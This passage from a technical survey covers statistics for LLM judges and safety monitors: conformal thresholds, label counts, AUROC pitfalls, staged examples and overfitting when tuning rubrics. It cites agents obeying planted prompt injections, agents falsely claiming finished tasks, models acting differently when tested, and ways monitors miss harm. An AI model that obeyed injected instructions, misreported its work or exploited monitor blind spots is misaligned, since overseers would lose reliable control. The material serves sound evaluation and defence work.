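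Conformal risk control doesn't directly provide this guarantee, because its proof requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. When the team raises the threshold, the judge settles fewer cases, but the share of mistakes among them can go up or down. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can increase, requiring instead that the chosen setting change little when one case is added or removed.

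Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold through a sequence of tests. They start with a very high threshold and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the calibration cases it would settle at that threshold. From that count they compute an exact upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the limit is below the target, they lower the threshold a little and test again, stopping at the first failure.

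Testing many thresholds normally requires a correction, but testing them in a fixed order makes one unnecessary. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if it passes the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. To guarantee 90% agreement at 90% confidence, the starting threshold must let through at least 22 labelled cases, even if the judge and people agree on all of them.

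How many more cases are needed depends on how far the judge's disagreement rate is below the target. If the judge disagrees with people on 14 of 200 cases (7%), those 200 cases are enough to certify a disagreement rate below 10%. If the observed rate is 9%, certifying the same limit takes about 1,600 settled cases.

Two later studies build on this approach. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, have the judge choose the best of ten answers rather than the better of two. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, use a cheap probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect high-stakes requests, and pass some of the requests to a larger model. All three methods aim for 90% confidence. Their results over repeated random splits of the data include:

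| | Calibration labels | Target agreement or accuracy | Average achieved | Splits that missed the target | Cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 500 | 85% | 86% | 9% | 37% |
| Li and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | about 1,500 | 81% | 88% | 5% | 36% |
| Pona and colleagues, four safety datasets | about 790 | 80% | 82% | 6% | 45% |

#### What the test adds

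Without a statistical test, a team would probably choose the lowest threshold at which agreement on the calibration cases reaches the target. When Jung and colleagues did this with GPT-4, the threshold met the target in 54% of splits on Chatbot Arena and 48% on a set of summaries. Pona and colleagues similarly found that an untested threshold missed its target in 44% of splits. A threshold chosen this way is about as likely to miss the target on new cases as to meet it.

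Jung and colleagues' test reduced coverage only slightly. On the summaries, with a 90% target, their tested system settled 56% of cases alone, compared with 58% for untested GPT-4. The tested system was a cascade in which the small model Mistral 7B judged first and passed unclear cases to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, with the permitted risk split equally among the three judges. The target affected coverage much more than the test did. On Chatbot Arena, lowering the target from 85% to 80% raised the share of cases that the cascade settled alone from 63% to 79%.

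Jung and colleagues also found that human annotators agreed with each other less on the cases the judges declined. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, against 90% on the cases the judges settled. A single human verdict is therefore less reliable on escalated cases, and a team may need several verdicts for each.

The test had larger drawbacks in Pona and colleagues' experiments. It raised the share of requests sent to the larger model from 21% to 45%, and in a third of splits no threshold passed. They had about 790 labelled examples for calibration, and used roughly 240 to shortlist thresholds and 550 to test them. Their method can also guarantee a limit on how many requests go to the larger model. This guarantee needs no trusted labels, because the team can see, without knowing the right answers, which requests its rule would send on.

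#### Does confidence have to track agreement?

When a judge chooses among ten answers, its probabilities spread thinly and its confidence predicts human agreement less well. Li and colleagues therefore split the decision into two steps. A conformal step first produces a shortlist that contains the human favourite with 90% probability. The judge then picks from the shortlist if its top choice leads the runner-up by enough, with a tested limit of 10% on mistakes at this step. Multiplying 90% by 90% gives the 81% target. This assumes that the favourite is no more likely to be missing from the shortlist when the judge is confident. The assumption is needed because the shortlist's 90% applies to all cases, not just those the judge settles.

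In experiments by Li and colleagues, one-step versions met the target in only 48% to 79% of splits, while the two-step versions met it in more than 90%. They attribute the one-step results to the weak link between confidence and agreement, since they say the one-step guarantee assumes that the two are linked. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* makes a similar criticism and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

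However, a fixed sequence of valid tests keeps its guarantee in any order, as Pona and colleagues note about their own version. A poor ordering should make the procedure stop early and escalate more cases, rather than miss its target. Some of the published figures also conflict. For one small judge on summaries, one-step agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet 54% of splits reportedly reached 81%. With that average and spread, at most about a third of splits could have done so. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that the one-step guarantee fails, though the two-step design may well let a judge settle more cases.

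#### Which cases the promise averages over

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) does use conformal risk control for escalation, but with a different guarantee. A primary model acts alone when its highest-scoring option leads the others by a wide enough margin. Otherwise a more cautious "guardian", either a model or a person, chooses among the leading options. The method limits the average loss over all cases, measured by the guardian's own scores, and a few hundred logged examples are enough to calibrate it. If the guardian is a model, these examples need no human labels, but the guarantee then depends on how good the guardian's scores are. Because the average includes cases that the guardian decided, the loss can be higher on cases where the primary model acts alone. If those are a fifth of all cases, an average loss of 2% overall could mean an average loss of 10% on them.

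Agreement has the same weakness when harm is rare. If one session in a thousand is harmful, a judge that never flags anything would pass any of these tests. The team needs a guarantee about the sessions the judge clears, for instance that at most one in a thousand is harmful.

By the formula for the smallest $n$, that requires people to check 2,995 cleared sessions and find none harmful. A judge that catches 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has only a 53% chance of passing this check, even though the harmful share of the sessions it clears is about a fifth of the limit. If people check about 4,740 cleared sessions instead, the team can allow one harmful session at the same confidence, and the judge's chance of passing rises to 74%.

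## How many labels does an alarm threshold need in practice?

In theory, 59 harmless sessions are enough to set a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. But thousands of labelled steps may include fewer than 59 independent cases, and even with plenty of cases, the resulting alarm may catch nothing.

### What counts as one case

If steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per step means that 40% of ten-step sessions and 64% of twenty-step sessions will have at least one false alarm. Real steps usually depend on one another, and Gao notes that the rate for ten-step sessions can then be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if every session with a false alarm has one at every step, and 50% if no session has more than one. The team can find the actual rate only by counting how many whole sessions contain a false alarm.

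Counting steps instead of sessions wouldn't reduce the labeling work, even if steps were independent. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step sessions, the false-alarm rate per step has to be about 0.51%. Certifying that rate takes 585 steps without a false alarm, about as many as the 590 in the 59 sessions needed when counting by session.

The number of independent cases can be much smaller than the number of scored steps. In one of Gao's test sets, 173 runs of a web agent produced 2,237 scored steps but only 28 independent harmless cases, because many runs were variants of the same task. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors agents that plan industrial maintenance, calibrates on whole equipment histories. A 5% target needs at least 19 histories, so the method couldn't set a threshold for a dataset that had only two.

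The right unit for counting cases depends on the review that follows an alarm. If a person reviews the whole session after an alarm, one session is one case. If an agent retries its tasks automatically and an alarm on any attempt triggers a human review, one case is a task with all its attempts.

### How a monitor can rank well and catch nothing

Researchers usually summarise a monitor's quality with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half:

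$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while an alarm threshold with a 5% target depends only on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

Suppose a monitor scores 8% of harmless sessions above every harmful session, because they look alarming for innocent reasons, and scores the other 92% below every harmful session. Its AUROC is 0.92, but it catches no harmful sessions at a 5% false-alarm rate and all of them at just over 8%. A second monitor scores 60% of harmful sessions above every harmless session, and its scores for the rest are distributed like those of harmless sessions. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it catches 62% of harmful sessions at a 5% false-alarm rate.

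Gao tested how much this matters for real monitors in four settings. Each monitor in the table combines a probe of a model's activations with information from the visible text, and each threshold is set with 95% confidence. A "negative" case is one without the event the monitor predicts.

| Event to predict | Negative cases for calibration | AUROC | Caught, 5% target | Caught, 10% target | False alarms, 10% target |
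|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B refuses a request | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| An agent obeys a planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| A web agent fails its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

In the AgentDojo test, an agent reads a tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The monitor scores the agent's state before its next action to predict whether the agent will carry out the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any harmless run scored above the threshold and as a detection if any harmful run did, so one case could count as both.

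A secondary monitor, which averaged the model's activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% target despite an AUROC of 0.92. The two results differ partly because the AUROC is for single attempts, while the threshold was based on the highest-scoring harmless attempt in each case.

At the 10% target, the monitors raised too many false alarms. The main probe raised them on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-based and combined monitors each raised them on 15 (20%). The monitors apparently behaved differently on the test set's user tasks, which Gao had kept separate from those in the calibration set. Bad luck in the calibration draw is an unlikely explanation, because if both sets came from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.2%.

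Gao acknowledges that this rests on little data. The plan required at least 40 harmful cases, but the experiment had only 38. It used one small model and one type of attack, and the choice of ten attempts made a large difference. With only the first attempt at each case, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% target, compared with 2 of 38 over ten attempts. The four settings therefore can't show how often monitors fail in general. Still, catching none of 38 rules out a detection rate above about 9% on cases like these.

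More labels would probably have helped for high-stakes requests. With 69 negative cases, a 5% target allows no false alarms in calibration. The threshold for the 10% target gave 2.3% false alarms on the test data and caught 74% of high-stakes requests, compared with 64% for the 5% target's threshold. With about 150 negative cases, a team would have had roughly even odds of certifying the higher-catching threshold for the 5% target. For refusals, more labels would have made little difference. The probe alone caught 72% at the 5% target, and a threshold with no safety margin for sampling error caught 75%, so perfect calibration would have added only about three points.

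A team can also train the monitor for the range of false-alarm rates it plans to use. When Gao tried this on refusals, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm target rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory test on data Gao had already examined. A version aimed at the 5% target made detection much worse.

### When simple thresholds keep their targets

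Schirmer and colleagues got better results with the same kind of threshold. In their first experiment, a model solved mathematical problems, and a separate model trained to judge whether each step was correct scored the steps. The monitor raised an alarm the first time a score fell below the threshold. Each complete solution counted as one case. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%.

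The experiments covered false-alarm targets from 5% to 50%, with ten runs for each. Thresholds set to limit the expected false-alarm rate met their targets on average, and those set to keep the rate within the target with high probability did so reliably. One of two versions of a more elaborate method, which updates the evidence of failure after every step, exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a faulty solution.

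The targets also held on two datasets of harmful outputs, but detection depended on the score. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs on FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on examples from the same dataset. Detection stayed below 80% on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and the score came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The gap was larger in the mathematics experiment. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions using the specialised scoring model, but about half using the probability Mistral gave to its own least likely token in each step, which requires no separate scoring model.

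The two sets of results are compatible because Schirmer and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same datasets, while Gao moved to new tasks, as most deployed agents do. Schirmer and colleagues' experiments show that the statistics work when the labelled cases resemble the later ones, but not how few labels would have been enough.

Coarse scores can make an alarm useless even with a valid threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sorts an agent's progress into a small number of risk states. With a 10% false-alarm target, 25 of 48 test runs produced monitors that never raised an alarm, because successful tasks had reached the highest-risk state so often that raising alarms even in that state would have exceeded the target. The same method did well on the τ²-Bench benchmark, where one configuration caught 84% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

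### Finding enough harmful cases

Harmless sessions are usually plentiful, so a team can calibrate for false alarms without much searching. Evidence about misses has to come from harmful sessions. To show at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the monitor must catch 29 harmful sessions out of 29, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. If one session in a thousand is harmful, people would have to read about 29,000 random transcripts to find that many, which would take over 4,800 hours at ten minutes each.

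Even a monitor with a true miss rate of only 2% has just a 56% chance of passing this test by catching all 29 harmful sessions. With 46 harmful sessions, the team can allow one miss, which raises the monitor's chance of passing to 77%. With 61, it can allow two, and the chance rises to 88%.

People can review transcripts where harm is more likely instead of picking them at random. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did this for AI "scanners" that search agent transcripts for faults in a benchmark, such as leaked answers or broken tools. They calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed faults for a useful estimate of sensitivity, which would take about 1,000 random transcripts if one in ten had a fault. So they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted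 each one by how many transcripts it represented.

They still found it hard to reach 100. For broken tools, people reviewed 167 of 895 transcripts. The scanner based on GPT-5.4 had an estimated sensitivity of 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have biased their verdicts towards it.

When harm is rare, the weights can make the estimate of sensitivity unreliable. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches 80 of them, for a true sensitivity of 80%, while wrongly flagging 4,995 others. If people read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged sessions, the flagged ones will include about eight harmful sessions, each standing for about ten in the full set. The 20 harmful sessions that the monitor missed are spread among 94,925 unflagged ones, so people have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. If they find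 none, the estimated sensitivity is 100%. If they find one, it stands for 190 sessions, and the estimate drops to about 30%.

A finer score can help. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) groups cases by score and samples the more suspicious ones in each group more often. This reduces the error of the estimate as long as every real failure is at least as likely to be sampled as it would be under random sampling. That condition fails for harmful sessions that the scoring model rates as completely innocent, which are the ones a team most needs to find.

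A second detection method can find some of the failures that a monitor misses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a much cheaper detector, based on the structure of the transcript, for spotting agents that say they have finished a task when they haven't. Each caught some failures that the other missed. Reports from people are also a useful check. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But employees report only what they notice, so their reports don't cover misbehaviour that is hard for both people and the monitor to see.

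### What staged examples can and can't replace

If real harm is too rare, a team can stage it by instructing a model to misbehave or planting an attack in the model's environment. This can supply hundreds of harmful cases within days. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains both staged and unprompted misbehaviour, so a team can check whether its monitor works equally well on both.

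A monitor may recognise how the examples were made instead of what the agent did. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent transcripts, and tested them on AgentDojo. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but only 0.52 on AgentDojo, statistically indistinguishable from chance. One of its strongest clues was the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training transcripts but only 5% of hijacked ones. AgentDojo also has giveaways, with five fixed phrases from its attacks appearing in 99.6% of hijacked transcripts and in no harmless ones.

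None of the five detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo. Meta's AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set, had an AUROC of 0.93 there without training on either dataset. This suggests that staged examples are safer for setting a threshold on a general-purpose monitor than for training a new one. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be inflated.

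Staged harmless cases can distort a threshold too. AgentDrift includes harmless transcripts designed to look suspicious. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 39% of these, but only 12% of ordinary harmless transcripts. A team that calibrates mostly on the suspicious-looking ones will set its threshold too high for normal traffic and miss more harm than necessary.

For some kinds of harm, staging an example doesn't provide a reliable label. If a researcher tells a model to lie, the model may be deceiving someone or just playing the role. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but probably insufficient on their own.

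Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids this by studying 8,600 real coding transcripts. But AI judges assessed the transcripts, so people still have to check enough of those assessments to know what the judges missed. Mohl and colleagues used staged faults to develop the scanners but didn't count those faults in the reported performance, which is a reasonable compromise.

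### What each rate is a share of

Published error rates for monitors use different denominators, so the same monitor can look excellent or useless depending on which rate a team reads. On τ²-Bench, at a single threshold, the structural detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* flags 10% of all runs and catches 72% of false claims of success, but half of its flags are false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of runs contain a false claim, and that the same false alarms make up about 5.4% of honest runs.

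*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39% to 58% of alarms from mainstream agent monitors were raised on safe runs. This is a share of alarms, so it is a poor guide to the false-alarm rate unless the base rate is known. With the error rates from the 200-transcript example, half of alarms are false if 6% of sessions are harmful, and 98% are false if 0.1% are harmful.

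Harmful cases usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of their detectors, with an AUROC of 0.88, caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of sessions that weren't hijacked. If half of all sessions were hijacked, 80% of its alarms would be real, but if 2% were hijacked, fewer than 8% of its alarms would be.

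A team can estimate how many labels it needs from the share of false alarms it will accept. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful, the monitor catches 80% of those, and the team wants at least half of its alarms to be real. The false-alarm rate must then be at most about 0.08%. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs roughly 3,740 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

People don't have to read them all. The team can run the monitor on 3,800 random sessions and have people read from the highest score downwards until they reach a harmless one, whose score becomes the threshold. Only about four of the 3,800 sessions are likely to be harmful, so nearly all of the unread ones count as harmless. This shortcut doesn't work for measuring misses, because any harmful sessions the monitor missed are among those nobody read. The team would still need harmful cases to check whether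 the monitor catches 80% of them at such a strict threshold.

Some guarantees limit missed harmful actions as a share of all actions, which makes them easy to satisfy when harm is rare. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a mobile phone. A "Guardian" model scores the risk of each tap, swipe or text entry that the agent proposes. If the score is below a threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to stop, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. The threshold comes from the rule already used for false alarms, $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$, where $n$ is the number of labelled actions and $k$ is how many of them are harmful but score below the threshold.

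The paper describes $\alpha = 1\%$ as allowing at most 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful. But $n$ includes actions the Guardian blocks, so the formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the Guardian allows 200, of which eight are harmful, the formula gives a rate of 0.8%, but 4% of the executed actions are harmful.

If only 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a limit of 1% is so loose that a Guardian with random scores could meet it. Among 1,000 labelled actions, ten of them harmful, the rule lets nine of the ten through.

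The harm rate on CORA's own benchmark depends heavily on which tasks are in the denominator. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, harmful executed actions made up 4.4% of all steps with CORA. Adding 150 harmless tasks and weighting both halves equally lowered the figure to 2.2% with the same controller. GPT-5 without any guard had a rate of 0.4% on the harmful tasks alone, well within a 1% limit. Some of the baseline figures are doubtful, however. For GPT-5, the paper reports a lower harm rate among executed actions (0.34%) than among all steps (0.40%), which is impossible under its own definitions.

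The guarantee also covers only the Guardian's decision. In one test with a 5% target, harmful executed actions made up 2.4% of the total at the calibrated threshold. In another test at the same threshold, they made up 5.7%, probably because the second model let through some actions that the Guardian had blocked.

A team can make the limit meaningful by setting it well below the base rate. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a limit of 0.1% requires the Guardian to stop at least nine in ten harmful actions. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 2,995 labelled actions, with no harmful one allowed through. About 30 of those would be harmful, about as many as the 29 harmful actions needed to show directly that the miss rate is below 10%.

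## How much can be tuned on one small set before it overfits?

The guarantees for thresholds assume that the team chose its monitor before looking at the labels. In practice, teams try several judges, reword the rubric and keep the version that agrees best with the gold set. Part of the winning score is then luck, which doesn't carry over to new cases. This is overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody trains a model on the labels.

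### Picking the best of many judges

In the earlier example, the best of 11 equally good judges gained nearly 10 points from luck on 40 labels. With 50 judges that are each right on 80% of cases in the long run, and 100 labels, the top score will on average be between 88% and 89% if their errors are independent. For $k$ equally good judges with accuracy $p$, the expected excess is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\ln k}{n}}.$$

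The number of labels $n$ matters much more than the number of judges $k$, because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm. The top score would be about 91% with 500 judges, and about 83% with 50 judges and 1,000 labels.

If errors are correlated at 0.5 between every pair of judges, the excess falls by about 30%, to roughly 6 points with 50 judges and 100 labels.

If all 50 judges are equally good, the team loses nothing by picking the one that scores highest by luck, although it will overestimate that judge's accuracy. If one judge is better than the rest, the team may pick a worse one. Suppose 49 judges have an accuracy of 80% and one has 85%. With 100 labels and independent errors, the better judge scores highest less than one time in five. With 1,000 labels, it does so about 95% of the time.

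The excess is larger for missed harm. Suppose the team with the 200 transcripts compares ten monitors on its 20 harmful sessions, and each monitor has a true miss rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured miss rate among the ten will be about 7% on average.

### What a longer menu costs

A team can limit this problem by listing all its candidates before it looks at the validation labels. With $k$ candidates, $n$ labels and any error measure between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every candidate's measured error is within

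$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. This combines two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of $k$ estimates going wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* provides a realistic menu. It considers six ways of combining judges and panels of one to seven judges, which makes 42 candidates. At 95% confidence, the margins in percentage points are:

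| Candidates | 100 validation labels | 1,000 validation labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 42 | 19 | 6 |
| 4,200 | 25 | 8 |
| Every subset of 38 judges | 39 | 12 |

The candidate with the lowest measured error can have a true error that exceeds the best candidate's by up to twice the margin, because the sample may understate its error and overstate the best candidate's. With 42 candidates, this difference can be as large as 39 percentage points with 100 labels and 12 with 1,000.

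These worst-case figures hold for any candidates. If all 42 are correct about 80% of the time, a normal approximation with the same correction for multiple candidates gives margins of about 13 and 4 points.

### Fitting a panel of judges

A panel of judges needs labels for fitting as well as for choosing. The regime map divides the gold set into three parts: one for ranking the judges, one for fitting the rule that combines their verdicts, and one for choosing among the fitted rules. It suggests a ratio of 1:2:1. Results barely changed across four ratios with the total number of labels fixed, so the exact split seems to matter little.

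The choice of combining rule matters more. The simplest rules use a weighted sum, with about one weight per judge. The most flexible is a full table, which lists every pattern of verdicts and estimates the human verdict separately for each. A table can represent any relationship, such as one judge being reliable only when another disagrees with it. But with seven judges that each answer "A", "B" or "tie", it requires 2,187 separate estimates, one for each pattern.

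Even with yes/no verdicts, seven judges can produce 128 patterns. If all were equally common, 800 labels would provide about six per pattern, and each estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Real judges often agree, so most patterns are rare and a small labeled set can miss them. In a test on safety verdicts, the seven-judge table fitted on 96 labels had no entry for the patterns in 21% of new cases, so it could only return the overall average for them.

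The researchers compared the two approaches 20 times, across four benchmarks and with 20 to 800 fitting labels. The simpler rules had a lower squared error in 16 comparisons, and in 11 of those the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table had a lower error in the other four, but never clearly. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 30 random splits of the same data as independent.

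The largest gap was on LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following, where the simpler rules had an error of 0.183 with 300 fitting labels and the table had 0.204. Always predicting 50% would give 0.25. On ratings of summaries, a table of all seven judges had an error of 0.059, compared with 0.045 for the best single judge and 0.043 for a weighted sum of the same seven.

The researchers also built an artificial case in which the table outperforms the weighted sum. The correct answer depended on whether an odd or even number of six judges gave a yes verdict. No weighted sum can express this rule, because changing any one verdict always reverses the answer. The table's error was 0.224 with 16 fitting labels, when 77% of new cases had verdict patterns that were absent from those labels. It fell to 0.061 with 512 labels, which covered every pattern. On the real benchmarks, adding terms for pairs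 of judges to the weighted sum brought no improvement, so real panels don't appear to have this kind of interaction between judges.

With very few labels, even choosing among simple rules can increase error. In tests with just 16 or 64 labels for everything, a default rule fixed in advance beat the selected rule in seven of eight comparisons, though one was nearly a tie. On RewardBench with 64 labels, selection raised the error from 0.025 to 0.032. Switching from the default only when another rule's lead exceeded the estimated noise recovered more than half of the loss in six of the seven cases where the default had won.

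*Calibrate, Don't Curate* favours keeping the whole panel, which in one experiment had 174 judges. This sounds like the opposite advice, but the method gives each judge only a single weight,

$$w_j = \ln\frac{c_j+1}{n_j-c_j+1},$$

where $c_j$ is the number of labelled cases that judge $j$ got right out of $n_j$. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a positive weight. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets an equally large negative weight, so its verdicts are just as useful once reversed. A judge that guesses gets a weight near zero. The method then adjusts the combined score with a curve that has three parameters.

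Both papers therefore favour rules with few numbers to fit for each judge. Searching for the best subset of judges is riskier because there are so many possible subsets. On RewardBench, adding judges one at a time to improve the result on labelled cases gave a log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) of 0.010 on new cases, compared with 0.006 for the full panel.

One benchmark result casts doubt on the size of these effects. Applying the same curve to the share of judges voting for an answer raised accuracy from 70% to 100%, but a curve fitted to a single score can't separate right from wrong majority votes that have the same score. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the correct answers had the same code in the data, so the curve learned to predict that code every time.

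The recommended minimum of 30 labels is doubtful too. It is based on a sudden improvement between 20 and 30 labels, but at 20 labels the method's results match a simpler method's to three decimal places on all four benchmarks. This suggests that the software switched methods somewhere in that range.

The paper also proves that adding a judge never makes the best possible prediction worse. But the theorem assumes that the team already knows how reliable each judge is, and the team needs the labels to learn that.

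### Rewording a rubric

A team that scores five drafts of a rubric has a menu much longer than five, because the menu includes every draft the team might have written after reading the labelled cases. At about 10 bits of information per word, there are some $2^{500}$ possible 50-word clauses. The menu bound would then require about 70,000 labels for a 5-point margin. With 100 labels, the margin is over 100 points, which is too wide to be informative.

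Most of those clauses are nonsense that nobody would try, so the real risk is smaller. It can still be large, because a team that keeps every edit that seems to help will also keep edits that raised agreement by chance. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, and each edit makes it decide a random tenth of cases again, still with an 80% chance of being right on each. These edits don't make the judge more accurate, but the team keeps any that raise agreement on its 100 labels. After about 25 edits, agreement on those labels will be around 90%, while agreement on new cases will still be 80%. With 1,000 labels, the same process would reach only about 83%.

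*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) is one of the few studies that report agreement on both the tuning labels and fresh ones. It repeatedly revised a judge's prompt to match 540 human labels, then checked the prompt on 108 more. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. For DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the model used during the revisions, agreement fell from 0.555 on the tuning labels to 0.350 on the fresh ones. For Kimi, which was not used for tuning, agreement barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.711.

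A sample of 108 gives only a rough estimate of kappa, but a drop of 0.2 is more than chance would usually produce. Kimi's stable result suggests that the fresh cases weren't simply harder. The prompt was probably fitted to DeepSeek's particular mistakes. The researchers chose Kimi as their main judge partly because of its result on the fresh labels, so even 0.711 may be slightly too high.

Many projects have far fewer labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled examples to tune the judge and 10 to check it. An automatic optimiser inserted labelled examples into the judge's prompt, and alignment with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. On one criterion, completeness, disagreements fell from seven to five, a difference of two verdicts that could easily be luck.

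Automated search makes it easy to try many more drafts. In one *SPLICE* (2026) experiment, a system repeatedly criticised and rewrote a judge's rubric to match human ratings on five criteria. This worked better than choosing the best of up to 15 drafts written without feedback. The final rubric added several scoring instructions, including one to "default high". That instruction presumably helps because these raters were generous, so it could make the judge worse at predicting stricter raters' scores.

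Choosing rubric edits without human labels avoids overfitting those labels, but agreement between automated judges is a poor substitute for them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three providers. They had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but not detectably more with experts (rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, the edits didn't produce the planned improvement in either kind of agreement.

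### What each look gives away

Rubric editing is a form of adaptive reuse, in which earlier results on a gold set influence what the team tries next. Each result reveals something about the labels. At the extreme, someone can learn a single item's label by changing the judge's verdict on that item alone and checking whether the judge's score goes up. An outsider could do the same if the team published exact scores.

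Overfitting can also be unintentional. Suppose a team uses 100 labels to score 100 judges that answer yes or no by tossing a coin. The best judge will agree with about 62% of the labels. If the team then reverses every judge that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will agree with about 79% of the labels, but it will be right only half the time on new cases. Combining the judges according to their scores fits the labels much more closely than choosing the best one.

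*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies how many averages, such as a judge's accuracy, a team can estimate from one dataset before overfitting to it. If the team chooses all the averages in advance, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of averages. If later choices can depend on earlier results, and the team sees the exact average over the dataset each time, the number of labels may have to grow in proportion to the number of averages.

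Adding a suitable amount of random noise to every answer raises the number of adaptive questions that can be answered with $n$ labels to roughly $n^2$. The noise makes each answer depend less on any one label, so the answers reveal less about the particular sample. Other methods can answer exponentially many questions, but they need impractical amounts of computing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do much better than $n^2$ when the questions can be of any kind.

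### How the reusable holdout works

The same group built a practical tool on this idea. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, divide the data into a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a holdout set, which only a program can read. The program has a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget. For each candidate that the analyst submits, it does the following:

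1. It calculates the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score, which the analyst could have calculated anyway.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score with noise added, takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
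5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the candidates don't overfit the training set, the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. The program can therefore answer a number of questions exponential in $n$, provided that no more than about $n^2$ of them draw on the budget. For a judge, the training set would be the labelled cases that the rubric's editor may read, and the holdout set would be cases the editor never sees.

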